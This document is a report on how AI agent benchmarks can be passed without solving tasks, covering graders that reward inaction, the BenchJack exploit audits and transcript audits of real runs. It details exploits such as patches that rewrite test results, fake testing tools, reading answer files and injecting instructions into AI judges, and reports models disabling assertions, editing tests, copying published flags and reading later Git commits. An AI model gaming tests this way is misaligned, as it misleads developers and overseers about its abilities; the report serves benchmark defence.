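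Evaluators can better estimate how many passes an agent owes to inaction by counting how often it leaves the database unchanged on solvable tasks that require a change. If this happens in a third of those runs, inaction could explain about six of the 19 passes on the other tasks. The estimate assumes that the agent is as likely to stall on a forbidden request as on a permitted one. The problem largely disappears for a very capable agent, since one that carries out 30 of 31 permitted requests is unlikely to have passed the forbidden ones by stalling.

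### WebArena's empty replies

WebArena, in which agents carry out requests on copies of websites, also contains tasks that nobody can complete. *WebArena* (2023) explains that people sometimes ask for things that the site doesn't support or their account doesn't permit, or ask questions that the available evidence can't settle. The idea comes from earlier tests that mixed unanswerable questions with ordinary ones. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", and a GPT-4 model judges whether the agent's answer matches it.

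Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply as equivalent to saying that the task is impossible. τ-bench's grader often needs no message at all, but WebArena's does check the agent's reply, so it could have required an explicit statement that the task is impossible. The effect is also much smaller than in τ-bench. They estimate that the judge and the lax text matching together inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

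WebArena Verified, a revised version of WebArena, replaces the original graders. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the WebArena Verified team audited the tasks and reference answers and introduced deterministic evaluators, which always give the same verdict on the same run. *Web$hell* (2026) describes these evaluators as checking the final response and the recorded interactions against criteria for each task. For an unsolvable task, the criteria can require the agent to answer "impossible" explicitly and reject a blank answer.

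Stricter checks can also reject correct work. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that one of the new evaluators checks for a specific browser request, which an agent never sends if it makes the same change through an API. The researchers therefore kept WebArena's original outcome checks for many tasks, along with the revised task descriptions. They also limited their main evaluation to 581 tasks with feasible objectives. This prevents agents from scoring on impossible tasks without doing any work, but it also means the evaluation no longer tests whether they can recognize such tasks.

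### Telling a refusal from inaction

Refusing is the correct response to a forbidden request, so an agent that leaves the database unchanged may seem to deserve to pass. An airline would not want an agent that pays forbidden refunds, and a benchmark without such requests would favor agents that agree to everything.

This is a good reason to include the tasks, but it doesn't justify grading them by the database alone. An agent that refuses for the right reason has looked up the reservation, applied the rule and explained the decision to the customer. The database looks the same if the agent crashes, misunderstands the request or refuses everybody. In 13 of 100 airline conversations that Barres and colleagues had people review, the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent success. If that happens during a forbidden request, the run can still pass.

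*SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025), provides evidence that look-ups affect the score much less than database changes do. It compared agents' runs with reference solutions, counting actions that change the database separately from those that only gather information. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change was associated with 96% lower odds of success, and each extra or missing look-up with 19% lower odds. For GPT-5, the figures were 87% and 4%, and the 4% was not statistically significant. A grader that examines mainly the final database would produce this pattern. However, the figures are correlations across all the airline tasks and do not isolate the impossible ones.

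The argument that these passes are deserved also depends on every task with an empty answer key being impossible. Cuadron and colleagues found at least three airline tasks where the key was empty by mistake. In one, the agent should have looked up a reservation and cancelled it. In another, it should have moved several flights to new dates and charged the card the customer named. In the third, the customer would pay no more than $100 for a change, and the agent should have booked a new basic economy ticket instead. The database check would have failed an agent that handled these requests correctly and passed a null agent.

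Correcting an answer key can also create a task that an agent passes by doing nothing. One original key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy permits this only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. This customer wanted neither, so the corrected key contains only two look-ups, which don't change the database. If the grader compares only the database, a null agent now passes this task.

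### What changed in τ-bench's successors

τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, keeps the original database and text checks but lets designers add others. One check uses a plain-language statement about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. Another confirms that the agent took each of the listed actions. Designers could use either check to separate refusal from inaction, by requiring an explanation or a look-up of the ticket.

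Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation, takes the first approach for airline tasks by having a grading model decide whether the agent met goals written in plain language. Such a model could make the same mistake as WebArena's judge, so evaluators should test it with a null agent. They should also test it with an agent that gives the same polite refusal to every request, because a judge that rejects silence may still accept an unexplained refusal. Required look-ups, by contrast, can fail an agent that learned the same fact another way.

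τ²-bench also adds a set of telecom tasks whose construction largely rules out the problem. Designers start with a fault, such as a phone left in airplane mode, and list the steps that repair it. Software then applies the steps and confirms that the task counts as solved only after the last one. This amounts to running a null agent on every task before release, along with agents that stop partway through.

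Accounts differ on how far τ²-bench repaired the older airline and retail tasks. Sierra's repository directs users to τ²-bench for its code fixes, and Barres and colleagues describe its airline and retail parts as verified. In December 2025, however, Cuadron and colleagues found that the tasks still had the faulty answer keys and vague instructions.

Cuadron and colleagues released their own corrected version, τ-bench Verified. They estimate that errors had capped scores on the original airline tasks at roughly 70%. A null agent, which does nothing, scores 38%, so a flawless agent would have passed only about 16 more tasks. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original tasks, seven points above the null agent, and 78.9% on the corrected ones, moving from last to first among the three models tested. Because the new version both corrected the answers and clarified the instructions, it is unclear how much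 each change contributed to the increase.

Princeton University researchers removed faulty tasks from the airline set instead of rewriting them. They kept 26 of the 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set. They excluded tasks for reasons that include wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the airline's policy and requests that are impossible only because they refer to past dates. Removing tasks that are impossible by accident also removes some that an agent might pass by doing nothing. But an agent could still pass tasks that deliberately call for a refusal by doing nothing if the grader still checks only the database.

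Sierra released τ³-bench, the latest version of its benchmark, on March 18, 2026, according to the website of Barres, the lead author of τ²-bench. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes corrected expected actions, clearer tasks and tighter evaluation criteria across the airline, retail and telecom parts. It credits many of the changes to Amazon's audit and to outside developers, including Anthropic. It doesn't report a null agent's score or separate results for forbidden requests.

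## Adversarial audits: exploits built to pass without solving

An adversarial audit can expose flaws that a null agent misses because exploiting them requires an action, such as replacing a test file. The auditor builds an exploit, a series of actions meant to pass tasks without solving them, and runs it through the benchmark's own evaluation harness to see whether it works. The hack rate is the share of tasks that the exploit passes.

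In spring 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, published three such audits. They cover different sets of benchmarks and count different things.

### Three audits and their figures

The first of these audits, *We Scored 100% on AI Benchmarks Without Solving a Single Problem* (Wang, 2026), appeared on April 2 and covered 13 benchmarks, including τ-bench, WebArena, OSWorld, GAIA and MLE-bench. An AI agent read each benchmark's grading code, then wrote and ran exploits without human help. It produced 45 confirmed exploits, and Wang rated all 13 benchmarks as critical risks. Some exploits affect a single task and others a whole benchmark, so the count does not measure how far scores could rise.

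The system used two detectors. In one, a language model compared task descriptions with the tests meant to check them. The other traced how data moves through the code, using conventional program analysis. Together they found all 50 entries in a catalog of known flaws from Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench and KernelBench. However, the group had kept improving the detectors until they found all 50, so the result does not show how many unknown flaws the detectors would miss.

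Later that month, the group demonstrated exploits on eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, without solving any tasks, the exploits scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

The third audit is the May paper by Wang and colleagues, which introduces an automated auditing system called BenchJack. They applied it to ten benchmarks, only five of which had been among the original 13. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and produced one working exploit for each benchmark:

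| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks passed by the exploit | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs bugs in Python projects | 500 of 500 | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairs code in several languages | 731 of 731 | 100% |
| FrontierSWE | Works on coding tasks for up to 20 hours | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | Works at a command line | 241 of 241 | 100% |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 369 of 369 | 100% |
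| WebArena | Carries out requests on websites | 812 of 812 | 100% |
| NetArena | Manages computer networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 99.4% |
| MLE-bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 | 98.7% |
| SkillsBench | Applies supplied instructions, called skills, to varied tasks | 79 of 88 | 89.8% |
| AgentBench | Does several kinds of tasks, including database queries | 300 of 903 | 33.2% |

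Wang and colleagues describe the results on nine of the ten benchmarks as near-perfect. SkillsBench falls a fraction of a point below 90%, although they write that only AgentBench falls below that mark. The exploit's nine misses on SkillsBench came from errors in setting up the containers, not from any defense. AgentBench's rate is low because it combines five kinds of tasks with separate graders, and the exploit works on only one kind. The paper gives two sizes for Terminal-Bench, 89 tasks in its overview and 241 in its account of the exploit, so it is unclear which version produced the result.

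OSWorld's score rose from 73% in April to 100% in May, probably because the auditors found a better exploit. A hack rate reflects the best exploit found so far, so a low rate is weak evidence that a benchmark is safe.

### How BenchJack builds an exploit

BenchJack guides a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code in these experiments, through three stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the agent sets up the benchmark, finds the scoring code and task files, and lists every task. It also maps the trust boundaries, the points where something a tested agent controls enters the grading software.

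The coding agent then runs the flaw scan, comparing the benchmark's design with a list of eight flaw classes and looking for faults in individual tasks. Automatic tools help it search the code for known dangerous patterns. For each flaw, the agent records the location, the affected tasks and one of four severity levels.

In the last stage, exploit construction, the agent writes a program that runs the benchmark and tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The agent then checks which tasks passed and revises the exploit to cover more.

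Each of the ten exploits has gone through the harness and received a score, whereas the 219 flaws from the scan are an AI auditor's reports from reading the code. BenchJack's instructions describe flaws at that stage as detected but not yet verified.

Anyone who can edit a harness can set the score to 100%, so an exploit shows nothing without some limits. BenchJack allows an exploit to use only information that a model could observe and actions that it could take in an official run. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, use a default or minimal scaffold, and leave the benchmark's files unchanged until the run begins. It also cannot rely on a mistake by the person running the evaluation.

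No AI model has to choose to cheat in these runs. Where a benchmark has a working default scaffold, BenchJack connects it to a program that returns prepared replies in place of a model. The exploit therefore tests whether the harness would accept certain actions, not whether a model would think of them. BenchJack has also read the grading code beforehand, an advantage that an agent in an ordinary run may lack.

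### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from reported cases of reward hacking and from earlier work, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. They turned the classes into a checklist for benchmark designers.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SkillsBench runs its tests in the agent's container, using testing programs that the agent can replace |
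| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench can do this with the agent's final answer to a database task |
| Unprotected AI judge | The agent's answer can contain instructions to the judge | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off from the grading instructions |
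| Weak text matching | A reply passes if it merely contains the answer | In WebArena, one reply that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes many tasks with a short numerical answer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A task can pass without the check it needs | OSWorld passes 30 tasks if the agent's last action is to declare the task infeasible |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file in a folder that the agent can change |
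| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than its task requires | MLE-bench gives agents unrestricted internet access |

Wang and colleagues' classes of flaws overlap, so their counts by class are approximate. They classify the main flaw in SWE-bench Verified as an isolation failure in one place, as trust in untrusted output in another, and partly as a gap in the scoring logic in a third.

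Flaws from different classes can also combine, as they do in MLE-bench. Its tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. MLE-bench splits each competition's public data into training and test sets and hides the test answers from the agent. But the script that splits the data is in the agent's container and uses a fixed random seed, so it always produces the same split. With internet access, an agent can download the original data, repeat the split and recover the test answers. The exploit did this and got perfect scores in 74 of the 75 competitions.

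Zhu and colleagues had credited MLE-bench with keeping agents away from the ground truth. Its lock protects the stored answers, but not answers that an agent can recompute. The exploit stretches BenchJack's rules, however, because they also forbid an agent from downloading files to cheat.

### SWE-bench Verified: test results from inside the patched container

SWE-bench Verified tests a submitted patch in a container, where pytest runs the developer's tests and reports whether each one passed. The grader runs outside the container, but its only information about the tests comes from the log produced inside.

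When pytest starts, it runs the code in any configuration file in the project that has a particular name. Programmers use these files to adjust how pytest runs tests and reports results. An agent can include such a file in its patch, and nine lines of code can change every result to a pass before it reaches the log. The harness leaves the file in place because it restores only the test files on its list.

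The patch can affect everything inside the container, so the grader should treat any output from the container as untrusted. Instead, the harness accepts the log as reliable. Hiding the developer's tests does not prevent this exploit, because the patch can make the log list them as passed even if they run and fail, and the agent does not need to know what they check.

Wang and colleagues submitted the same patch for every task and passed all 500. The patch has nothing to do with any of the bugs, so passing is no evidence that the agent can repair code. Anyone who read the patch would notice the extra file, but scoring doesn't require anyone to read it.

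SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement, had a similar flaw. The script that turns its test log into a list of results was in the same container as the patch. For most projects, the exploit replaced this script with one that reports every test it can find as passed. The grader checks only that the required tests are among those reported as passed, so listing extra tests doesn't affect the result. The exploit passed all 731 tasks. Developers who switched to SWE-bench Pro to avoid leaked questions therefore still had a benchmark whose results an agent could overwrite.

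### WebArena: an answer file within the browser's reach

WebArena keeps its tasks in plain text files that also contain the reference answers. One task, for example, asks for the best-selling product of 2022, and its file includes the product's name. All 812 answers are on the computer where the agent's browser runs.

In the April 2 audit, Wang exploited this with a program written for the purpose, which opened the file, looked up each task and returned the answer. This shows that the answers were poorly protected, but it shows little about the models that WebArena tests, which act through a browser and cannot open a file unless their tools allow it. A critic could reasonably say that the person who wrote the program cheated, since no model working under the normal rules could have done the same.

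This criticism does not apply to the BenchJack exploit, which uses only the browser. WebArena limited agents to a browser but let that browser open files on the local disk as well as the test websites. An agent that knew or guessed the location of the answer file could therefore open it like a web page and submit the answer.

The reported hack rate of 100% probably overstates what a model could do. WebArena grades 335 of its 812 tasks (41%) by text matching alone, and copying the answer from the file is enough to pass these. Other tasks check whether the agent ended at the right web address, which is also in the file. But some tasks check the contents of a page, and for these the exploit used a substitute website that displayed the content the grader checked for. For tasks graded by an AI judge, the program that stood in for the agent's model also stood in for the judge and approved the answer.

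In an official run, a model controls neither the websites nor the judge, so these passes break BenchJack's own rule. A real judge would probably still accept many of the copied answers, since they match the reference. A model could therefore likely pass well over 41% of the tasks by reading the file, but the experiment does not show that it could pass all of them.

### Frontier-CS: submissions inside the grader's own process

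Frontier-CS, a benchmark of computer science problems, was among the 13 in the first audit. (FrontierSWE, in the May audit, is a different benchmark.) In the research track of Frontier-CS, the agent submits a program, and the grader runs it and scores it out of 100, for instance on how much faster it is than a reference version.

The Frontier-CS grader loaded submitted programs into the same Python process it ran in. Operating systems normally run each program in a separate process with its own memory, so that one program cannot alter another. Within a single Python process, any code can change the functions that other code uses, so a submission could replace the grader's scoring function with one that always reports full marks. Wang's exploit did this and scored 100 out of 100 without containing a solution.

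The grader needed to be isolated from the submission, but both ran in the same container, which only separated them from the computer outside. Protecting the scoring function alone would not have been enough. Wang lists other ways for a submission to get a false score, such as changing the comparison function so that it always finds a match, or overwriting the reference timings.

The memory leak in KernelBench was a milder version of the same fault. In Frontier-CS, a submission could rewrite the grader itself.

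Four of the BenchJack paper's six authors had also helped create Frontier-CS. Even people who study such flaws can evidently build one into their own benchmark, which is a reason to have someone attack a benchmark before its release.

### Why a few shared flaws outweighed many single-task bugs

Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, a bug in a single task can add at most 0.2 percentage points to an agent's score, so the agent would have to find 100 such bugs, each in a different task, to gain 20 points. A flaw in the harness exposes all 500 tasks, and the agent has to find it only once.

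Wang and colleagues found relatively few isolation failures, but these usually applied to a whole benchmark. Code execution in the grader and gaps in the scoring logic were more common, but often needed a separate approach for each task. The paper names an isolation failure or trust in untrusted output as the main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks. This explains why the hack rates are so high even though most flaws in some classes are hard to exploit across many tasks.

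Terminal-Bench has flaws of both kinds. Wang describes one task that asks the agent to calculate investment risk in C. One test checks that a compiled C module exists, but the tests for accuracy and speed call a separate Python program. An agent can therefore pass with an empty C module by doing the calculation in Python. This flaw affects only that task.

The makers of Terminal-Bench 2 tried hard to remove such bugs. According to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the makers also had an adversarial agent try to cheat on every one. Gabor then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well the tests covered each task, and it gave 15 tasks low ratings. Gabor dismissed two as false alarms and could not judge three. In one of the remaining ten, an agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but a folder it can see contains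 copies of the finished files. The tests compare only the contents of the files, so the agent can pass by copying them. If Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, as the BenchJack paper's overview says, exploiting all ten could add about 11 points to an agent's score.

BenchJack passed every Terminal-Bench task with one exploit. Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the same container where the agent worked, and the agent has full control over the programs installed there. The exploit replaces a program that the test script uses to download its testing tool, so the script installs a fake tool that reports success. Reviewers who check tasks one at a time can easily miss this flaw because it isn't in any single task.

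*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 environments from popular benchmarks for command-line agents, along with 3,632 recorded exploits. The exploits are specific to the tasks, and Bercovich and colleagues consider them harder to patch than flaws in a harness, presumably because each task needs its own repair. A shared flaw can in principle be fixed in one place, although BenchJack's patching experiments suggest that this often requires a new design.

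Single-task bugs may also distort real scores more than one would expect from their hack rates. An agent searching the folders for useful material may find the finished website files and copy them without looking for a loophole. It is much less likely to replace a download program by accident.

### Exploitable and exploited

A working exploit proves that a benchmark could report a false score, but not that any published score is false. For example, FieldWorkArena, a benchmark from Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University, uses data from real sites to test agents on work in factories, warehouses and shops. The function that was supposed to check the agent's answer checked only whether the agent had sent the last message. If it had, the function gave full marks regardless of what the message contained, so an empty answer passed every task.

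A commenter in Anon84's Hacker News thread about the April demonstration, *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, objected that if FieldWorkArena really accepted any answer, every agent on its leaderboard would score close to 100%. The commenter concluded that the faulty function may be in code that nobody uses for real results.

The objection is plausible. Fujitsu directs users to a leaderboard to find the best AI technology, which would be pointless if every entry had full marks. *FieldWorkArena* (2025), the benchmark's paper, proposes new metrics for judging answers and tests existing models to clarify the field's current challenges. These results probably came from scoring software different from the public code. The exploit would still matter to anyone who downloaded that code and relied on the faulty function. To settle the question, someone would have to establish which software produced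 the leaderboard or submit an empty answer to it.

The objection works because FieldWorkArena's flaw benefits every agent that replies, whether or not it tries to cheat. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, only an agent that adds the special file benefits. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. A score below 100% shows that the agent did not successfully use this exploit on every task, but it may have done so on some.

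A small extension of the earlier formula shows what an audit leaves open. Let c again be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, h the hack rate, and q the share of its otherwise failed attempts at exploitable tasks in which it uses the exploit. If the exploitable tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, and the grader makes no other errors, then

observed score = c + (1 − c)hq.

When h is 1, an agent that solves 80% of the tasks and never cheats scores 80%, and so does an agent that solves 75% and uses the exploit on a fifth of the rest. BenchJack estimates h but not q, so its results don't distinguish these two agents. If q is zero, the scores are correct even when the hack rate is 100%.

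A low q is plausible because an agent has to discover the flaw during the run, often without seeing the grader, and then exploit it instead of continuing with the task. But the code of many benchmarks is public, so a model may have seen it in training. More capable models should also find flaws more easily.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BenchJack mainly shows that benchmarks can be exploited, that they have not shown frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might find some of the exploits hard to construct. To argue that the danger is real, they rely on incidents that others have documented, and they misdescribe one of these. They write that OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that incorrect solutions could pass, but the faults in that audit mostly caused tests to reject correct solutions.

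The April 2 post makes the stronger claim that broken benchmarks distort training and mislead decisions about deployment. The exploits alone do not support this, because the harm depends on how often agents use them. But even flaws that agents seldom exploit can matter in training. If developers reward a model for its score in a flawed environment, finding a loophole once by chance makes the model more likely to use it again. Even if q starts low, it may therefore rise during training.

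Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start and attack them before release. They argue that monitoring transcripts is costly and unreliable, and can catch an exploit only after an agent has used it. They acknowledge that people could also use BenchJack to cheat on public leaderboards by finding a flaw and building an agent to exploit it, even if the model itself is not inclined to cheat. But they judge that helping designers find and fix flaws outweighs this risk.

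## Transcript audits: what agents did in recorded runs

BenchJack's hack rates don't measure how often agents cheat when nobody has built an exploit for them. Evaluators can investigate this by examining transcripts of ordinary runs. CAISI in the United States, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published audits of this kind between late 2025 and July 2026.

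All three used language models to search the transcripts. NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behavior such as cheating. CAISI put the share of runs that passed by cheating on one benchmark at 0.3%. At that rate, a person who reads 100 random transcripts has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance.

### CAISI's search through its old logs

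*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched transcripts from its earlier evaluations for cheating. Because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, the models and the number of runs per task differ between benchmarks. Three language models read each transcript along with the task's score and information about the intended solution, such as the developer's fix. They also received a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to exclude, and a general category for any other kind.

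Each reviewer model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average of at least 5. The reviewers used a separate flag for cheating that led directly to a pass, and people checked every successful case before CAISI published it. Hamin and Edelman give the resulting shares, and CAISI names the models:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs that passed this way | Models |
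|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (three runs), o3 (one run) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (two runs) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% | o4-mini (five runs) |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

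The SWE-bench Verified figures cover one run by each of five models on 498 tasks, or 2,490 runs. Averaging over the models hides how concentrated the cheating was. o4-mini wrote code to fit the tests in 1.0% of its runs, while CAISI found no successful cheating of either kind by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. A gain of one percentage point matters little unless two models are nearly tied.

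In one of o4-mini's five cases, certain keys and values overlapped, which made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line that stops the program when a condition does not hold. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but the agent disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

Cybench's 40 tasks come from past capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system or examine files to find a secret string, the flag. Contestants and organizers often publish walkthroughs afterwards. GPT-5 and o3 searched for these walkthroughs with their ordinary coding tools, and in some runs they copied the flag straight from one. CAISI found no successful look-ups by the older or weaker models it had tested on Cybench, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

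Agents also found one Cybench flag without going online, because a task's configuration file accidentally included it. Cybench keeps its answers in a separate container, but this does not protect an answer that also appears in a file the agent can read.

### Crashing the server on CVE-Bench

A CVE is an entry in a public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench gives the agent a server running vulnerable software and asks it to exploit a particular CVE. To prove it has, the agent must cause a specified effect on the server, such as creating a certain file or making the server unresponsive. The grader repeatedly checks whether the effect has occurred, but not how the agent caused it.

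In one task, the agent was supposed to craft a request that would send the vulnerable program into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a pass, even though this attack requires no knowledge of the vulnerability.

CAISI's internal version has 15 tasks, some of them private, and several contained a loophole that more than one model found. This helps explain why the rate is so much higher than on the other two benchmarks. A few bugs matter more among only 15 tasks, and these were easy enough for GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models that used them. A rate of 4.8% could change a conclusion, unlike a difference of one point on SWE-bench Verified. If a model exploited the intended vulnerability in 10% of its runs, another 4.8 points from loopholes would raise its score by almost half.

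CVE-Bench's developers have since released an updated version that closes several such loopholes, and CAISI plans to adopt the changes. The 4.8% figure therefore applies to the version CAISI used, not the current public one.

### Attempts that failed

CAISI's reviewer models flagged many more attempts than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, for instance by combining words from the task description. Some models guessed in most of their runs, but none of the 14 ever guessed correctly.

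Agents on Cybench and CVE-Bench also edited the copy of the target's source code that evaluators had given them to study, removing protections or making the program easier to attack. These edits had no effect on the real target, which ran on another machine. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models changed test files at least once, and o4-mini did so most often, in eight instances. The models altered expected results, suppressed errors or skipped failing tests. The evaluation harness restored the original files before grading, so these attempts failed too. Without that step, some of the edits would probably have turned failures into passes.

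During an ordinary run, o3 tried to make the tests load a newer copy of the library, in which the bug was already fixed, for example by adding a file that Python runs automatically when it starts. It never succeeded, but this approach resembled Wang and colleagues' exploit for SWE-bench Verified in the Berkeley audits, which also relied on an added file that the harness does not remove.

A low rate of successful cheating is therefore weak evidence that agents leave loopholes alone, because the harness may have blocked them or they may have chosen the wrong method. Evaluators need to look at successful cheating to measure how much it raised a score. Attempts, including failed ones, are more useful for judging what might happen if a defense failed or a model became more skillful.

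### The repair in SWE-bench's version history

In the best-documented look-ups on coding benchmarks, the answer was in the agent's own copy of the project, so the agent did not need the internet. The projects in SWE-bench use Git, which stores each change to the code as a commit. To set up a task, the harness copies the project and resets it to the commit before the repair. The reset changes the files in the working folder, but later commits can remain in the stored history. Git's ordinary log lists only the commits that led to the current state, but an agent that asks for all stored commits can find the repair, read its description and copy its code.

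SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later commits, but it left some in place. Users discovered the leak in 2025 by reading transcripts. In one run, an agent working on the testing program pytest noticed that a later version had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

The maintainers released new containers without the later commits. They said that only recent models had used the leak, and only in a small fraction of runs, but they based this on a quick search and had no automatic way to check all the transcripts. CAISI's check gives some support to their estimate. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had opened later commits in some runs, including one that changed tests related to the bug the model was fixing, but had never opened the repair itself.

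The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, found the same fault in SWE-bench Pro while testing models for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents finding fixes in the version history and downloading repaired code from the projects' public pages. The original setup reset the project to the earlier commit but removed nothing from the history.

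This time, some models used the leak often. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes the coding benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed runs on SWE-bench Pro and classed more than 12% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as cheating. Most other models ignored the history.

CAIS repaired its copy of the benchmark by giving the agent a new history with a single commit and moving the original to a hidden folder until grading starts. It also blocked the main addresses of GitHub, where the projects publish their code. However, the original history is still in the agent's container, so an agent that searched widely enough could find it. The GitHub block does not cover the services from which programmers install packages, and o3 had used one of these to get newer code in CAISI's runs. CAIS warns that more powerful models may find other ways around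 its fixes, and that copies of the benchmark from other sources may still have the original fault.

### IQuest-Coder-V1: 122 runs and 26 passes

Repairing a benchmark doesn't help if evaluators keep using the old version. In early 2026, IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model with 40 billion parameters, and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It also published the transcripts, and outside readers found that the agent had consulted the Git log in 24.4% of the runs. IQuestLab had used outdated containers that still held the later commits. It repeated the evaluation in the official environment, and *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review of the model, gives the corrected score of 76.2%.

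The agent looked at the log in 122 of the 500 runs (24.4%). But when the later commits were removed, its score fell by only 26 passes, from 407 to 381.

An agent that reads the commit log does not always find the repair. It may be reading old commits to learn why the code looks as it does, as programmers do. Even an agent that finds the repair may gain nothing from it, because it might have solved the task anyway or might copy the code badly and still fail. Access to later commits changes the score only if the agent passes with them and would have failed without them.

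The relation can be written as a formula. Let L be the share of runs in which the agent consulted the log, a its pass rate in those runs, and b its pass rate on the same tasks without the later commits. If results on the other tasks stay the same, then

fall in score = L(a − b).

With a fall of 0.052 and L at 0.244, a − b is about 0.21. For example, if the agent passed 90% of these tasks with the leak, it would have passed about 69% without it. The estimate is rough because a second run also gains and loses some passes by chance, and the 26 is the net of all these changes.

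Counting all 122 runs as failures instead would give a much lower score. If all of them had passed, 285 passes would remain, or 57.0%. This estimate of the model's ability is too low, because it assumes that the agent could not have solved any of these tasks without help. Repeating the runs in a clean environment would measure this ability directly, but an outsider would need access to the model and enough money for another 500 runs.

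### Published solutions on Cybench

Stein, Brown and colleagues introduced a search method called Meerkat in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (April 2026). CAISI's reviewer models read one transcript at a time, whereas Meerkat first groups similar transcripts into a hierarchy of clusters. It then gives an AI agent the transcripts, the clusters and a plain-language description of what should not happen, such as passing tests through a shortcut. The agent compares transcripts within and between clusters, looks more closely at suspicious ones and returns a score for each, with the evidence.

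Grouping helps most when no single transcript contains enough evidence. An agent's own shortcut is usually visible in one transcript, so grouping helps less there. Stein and colleagues tested this on collections of transcripts in which they already knew which agents had cheated. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every case of cheating above every case without it. In one collection, with 100 transcripts per group, Meerkat scored 0.89 and a monitor that read each transcript separately scored 0.79. In another, the simpler monitor scored slightly higher than Meerkat, 0.52 to 0.48. Both comparisons used the same language model, Qwen3.5.

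The researchers then applied Meerkat to 464 successful Cybench runs from a public collection, which covered all 40 tasks and 19 models. In 16 runs (3.4%), across 13 tasks and four models, the agent passed by using a published solution.

The agents usually tried to solve the challenge first. In one cryptography task, GPT-5.3-Codex worked on the cipher for about twenty turns before searching for walkthroughs of that exact challenge. It found a solution script, ran it on the local file and submitted the resulting flag. In another, GPT-5.4 worked for more than thirty turns, considered whether to continue or look for a published solution, then downloaded the official one from the competition's repository.

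GPT-5.4 also looked up a flag after working out how to escape from a restricted Python environment, which was the point of the task. The container did not hold the original flag file, and the agent found the published flag and submitted that. Cybench uses a different string, so it rejected the submission. Replacing published flags prevents agents from scoring with copied flags, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.3-Codex, which ran a published script on the task's own data.

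Stein and colleagues describe cheating on Cybench as about four times as prevalent as earlier work had estimated. That ratio comes from comparing their 16 cases with CAISI's four, but the two audits covered different runs. The percentages are not comparable either, because CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all its Cybench logs, while the 3.4% is a share of successful runs only. The higher count may reflect the newer models in the public collection, a better search or simply a different set of runs.

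The paper's total of 36 runs with look-ups is too high. Besides the 16 successes, it includes 11 runs in which the agent tried to cheat, failed and then solved the challenge legitimately, and nine false alarms that the researchers corrected by hand.

### Faked demonstrations on BountyBench

Meerkat also found grader gaming on BountyBench, a benchmark about finding vulnerabilities in real software. Stein and colleagues examined 76 transcripts from ten tasks and nine models. The agent must write a script that demonstrates a vulnerability. The grader runs the script and passes it if it succeeds on the vulnerable code and fails on a patched version.

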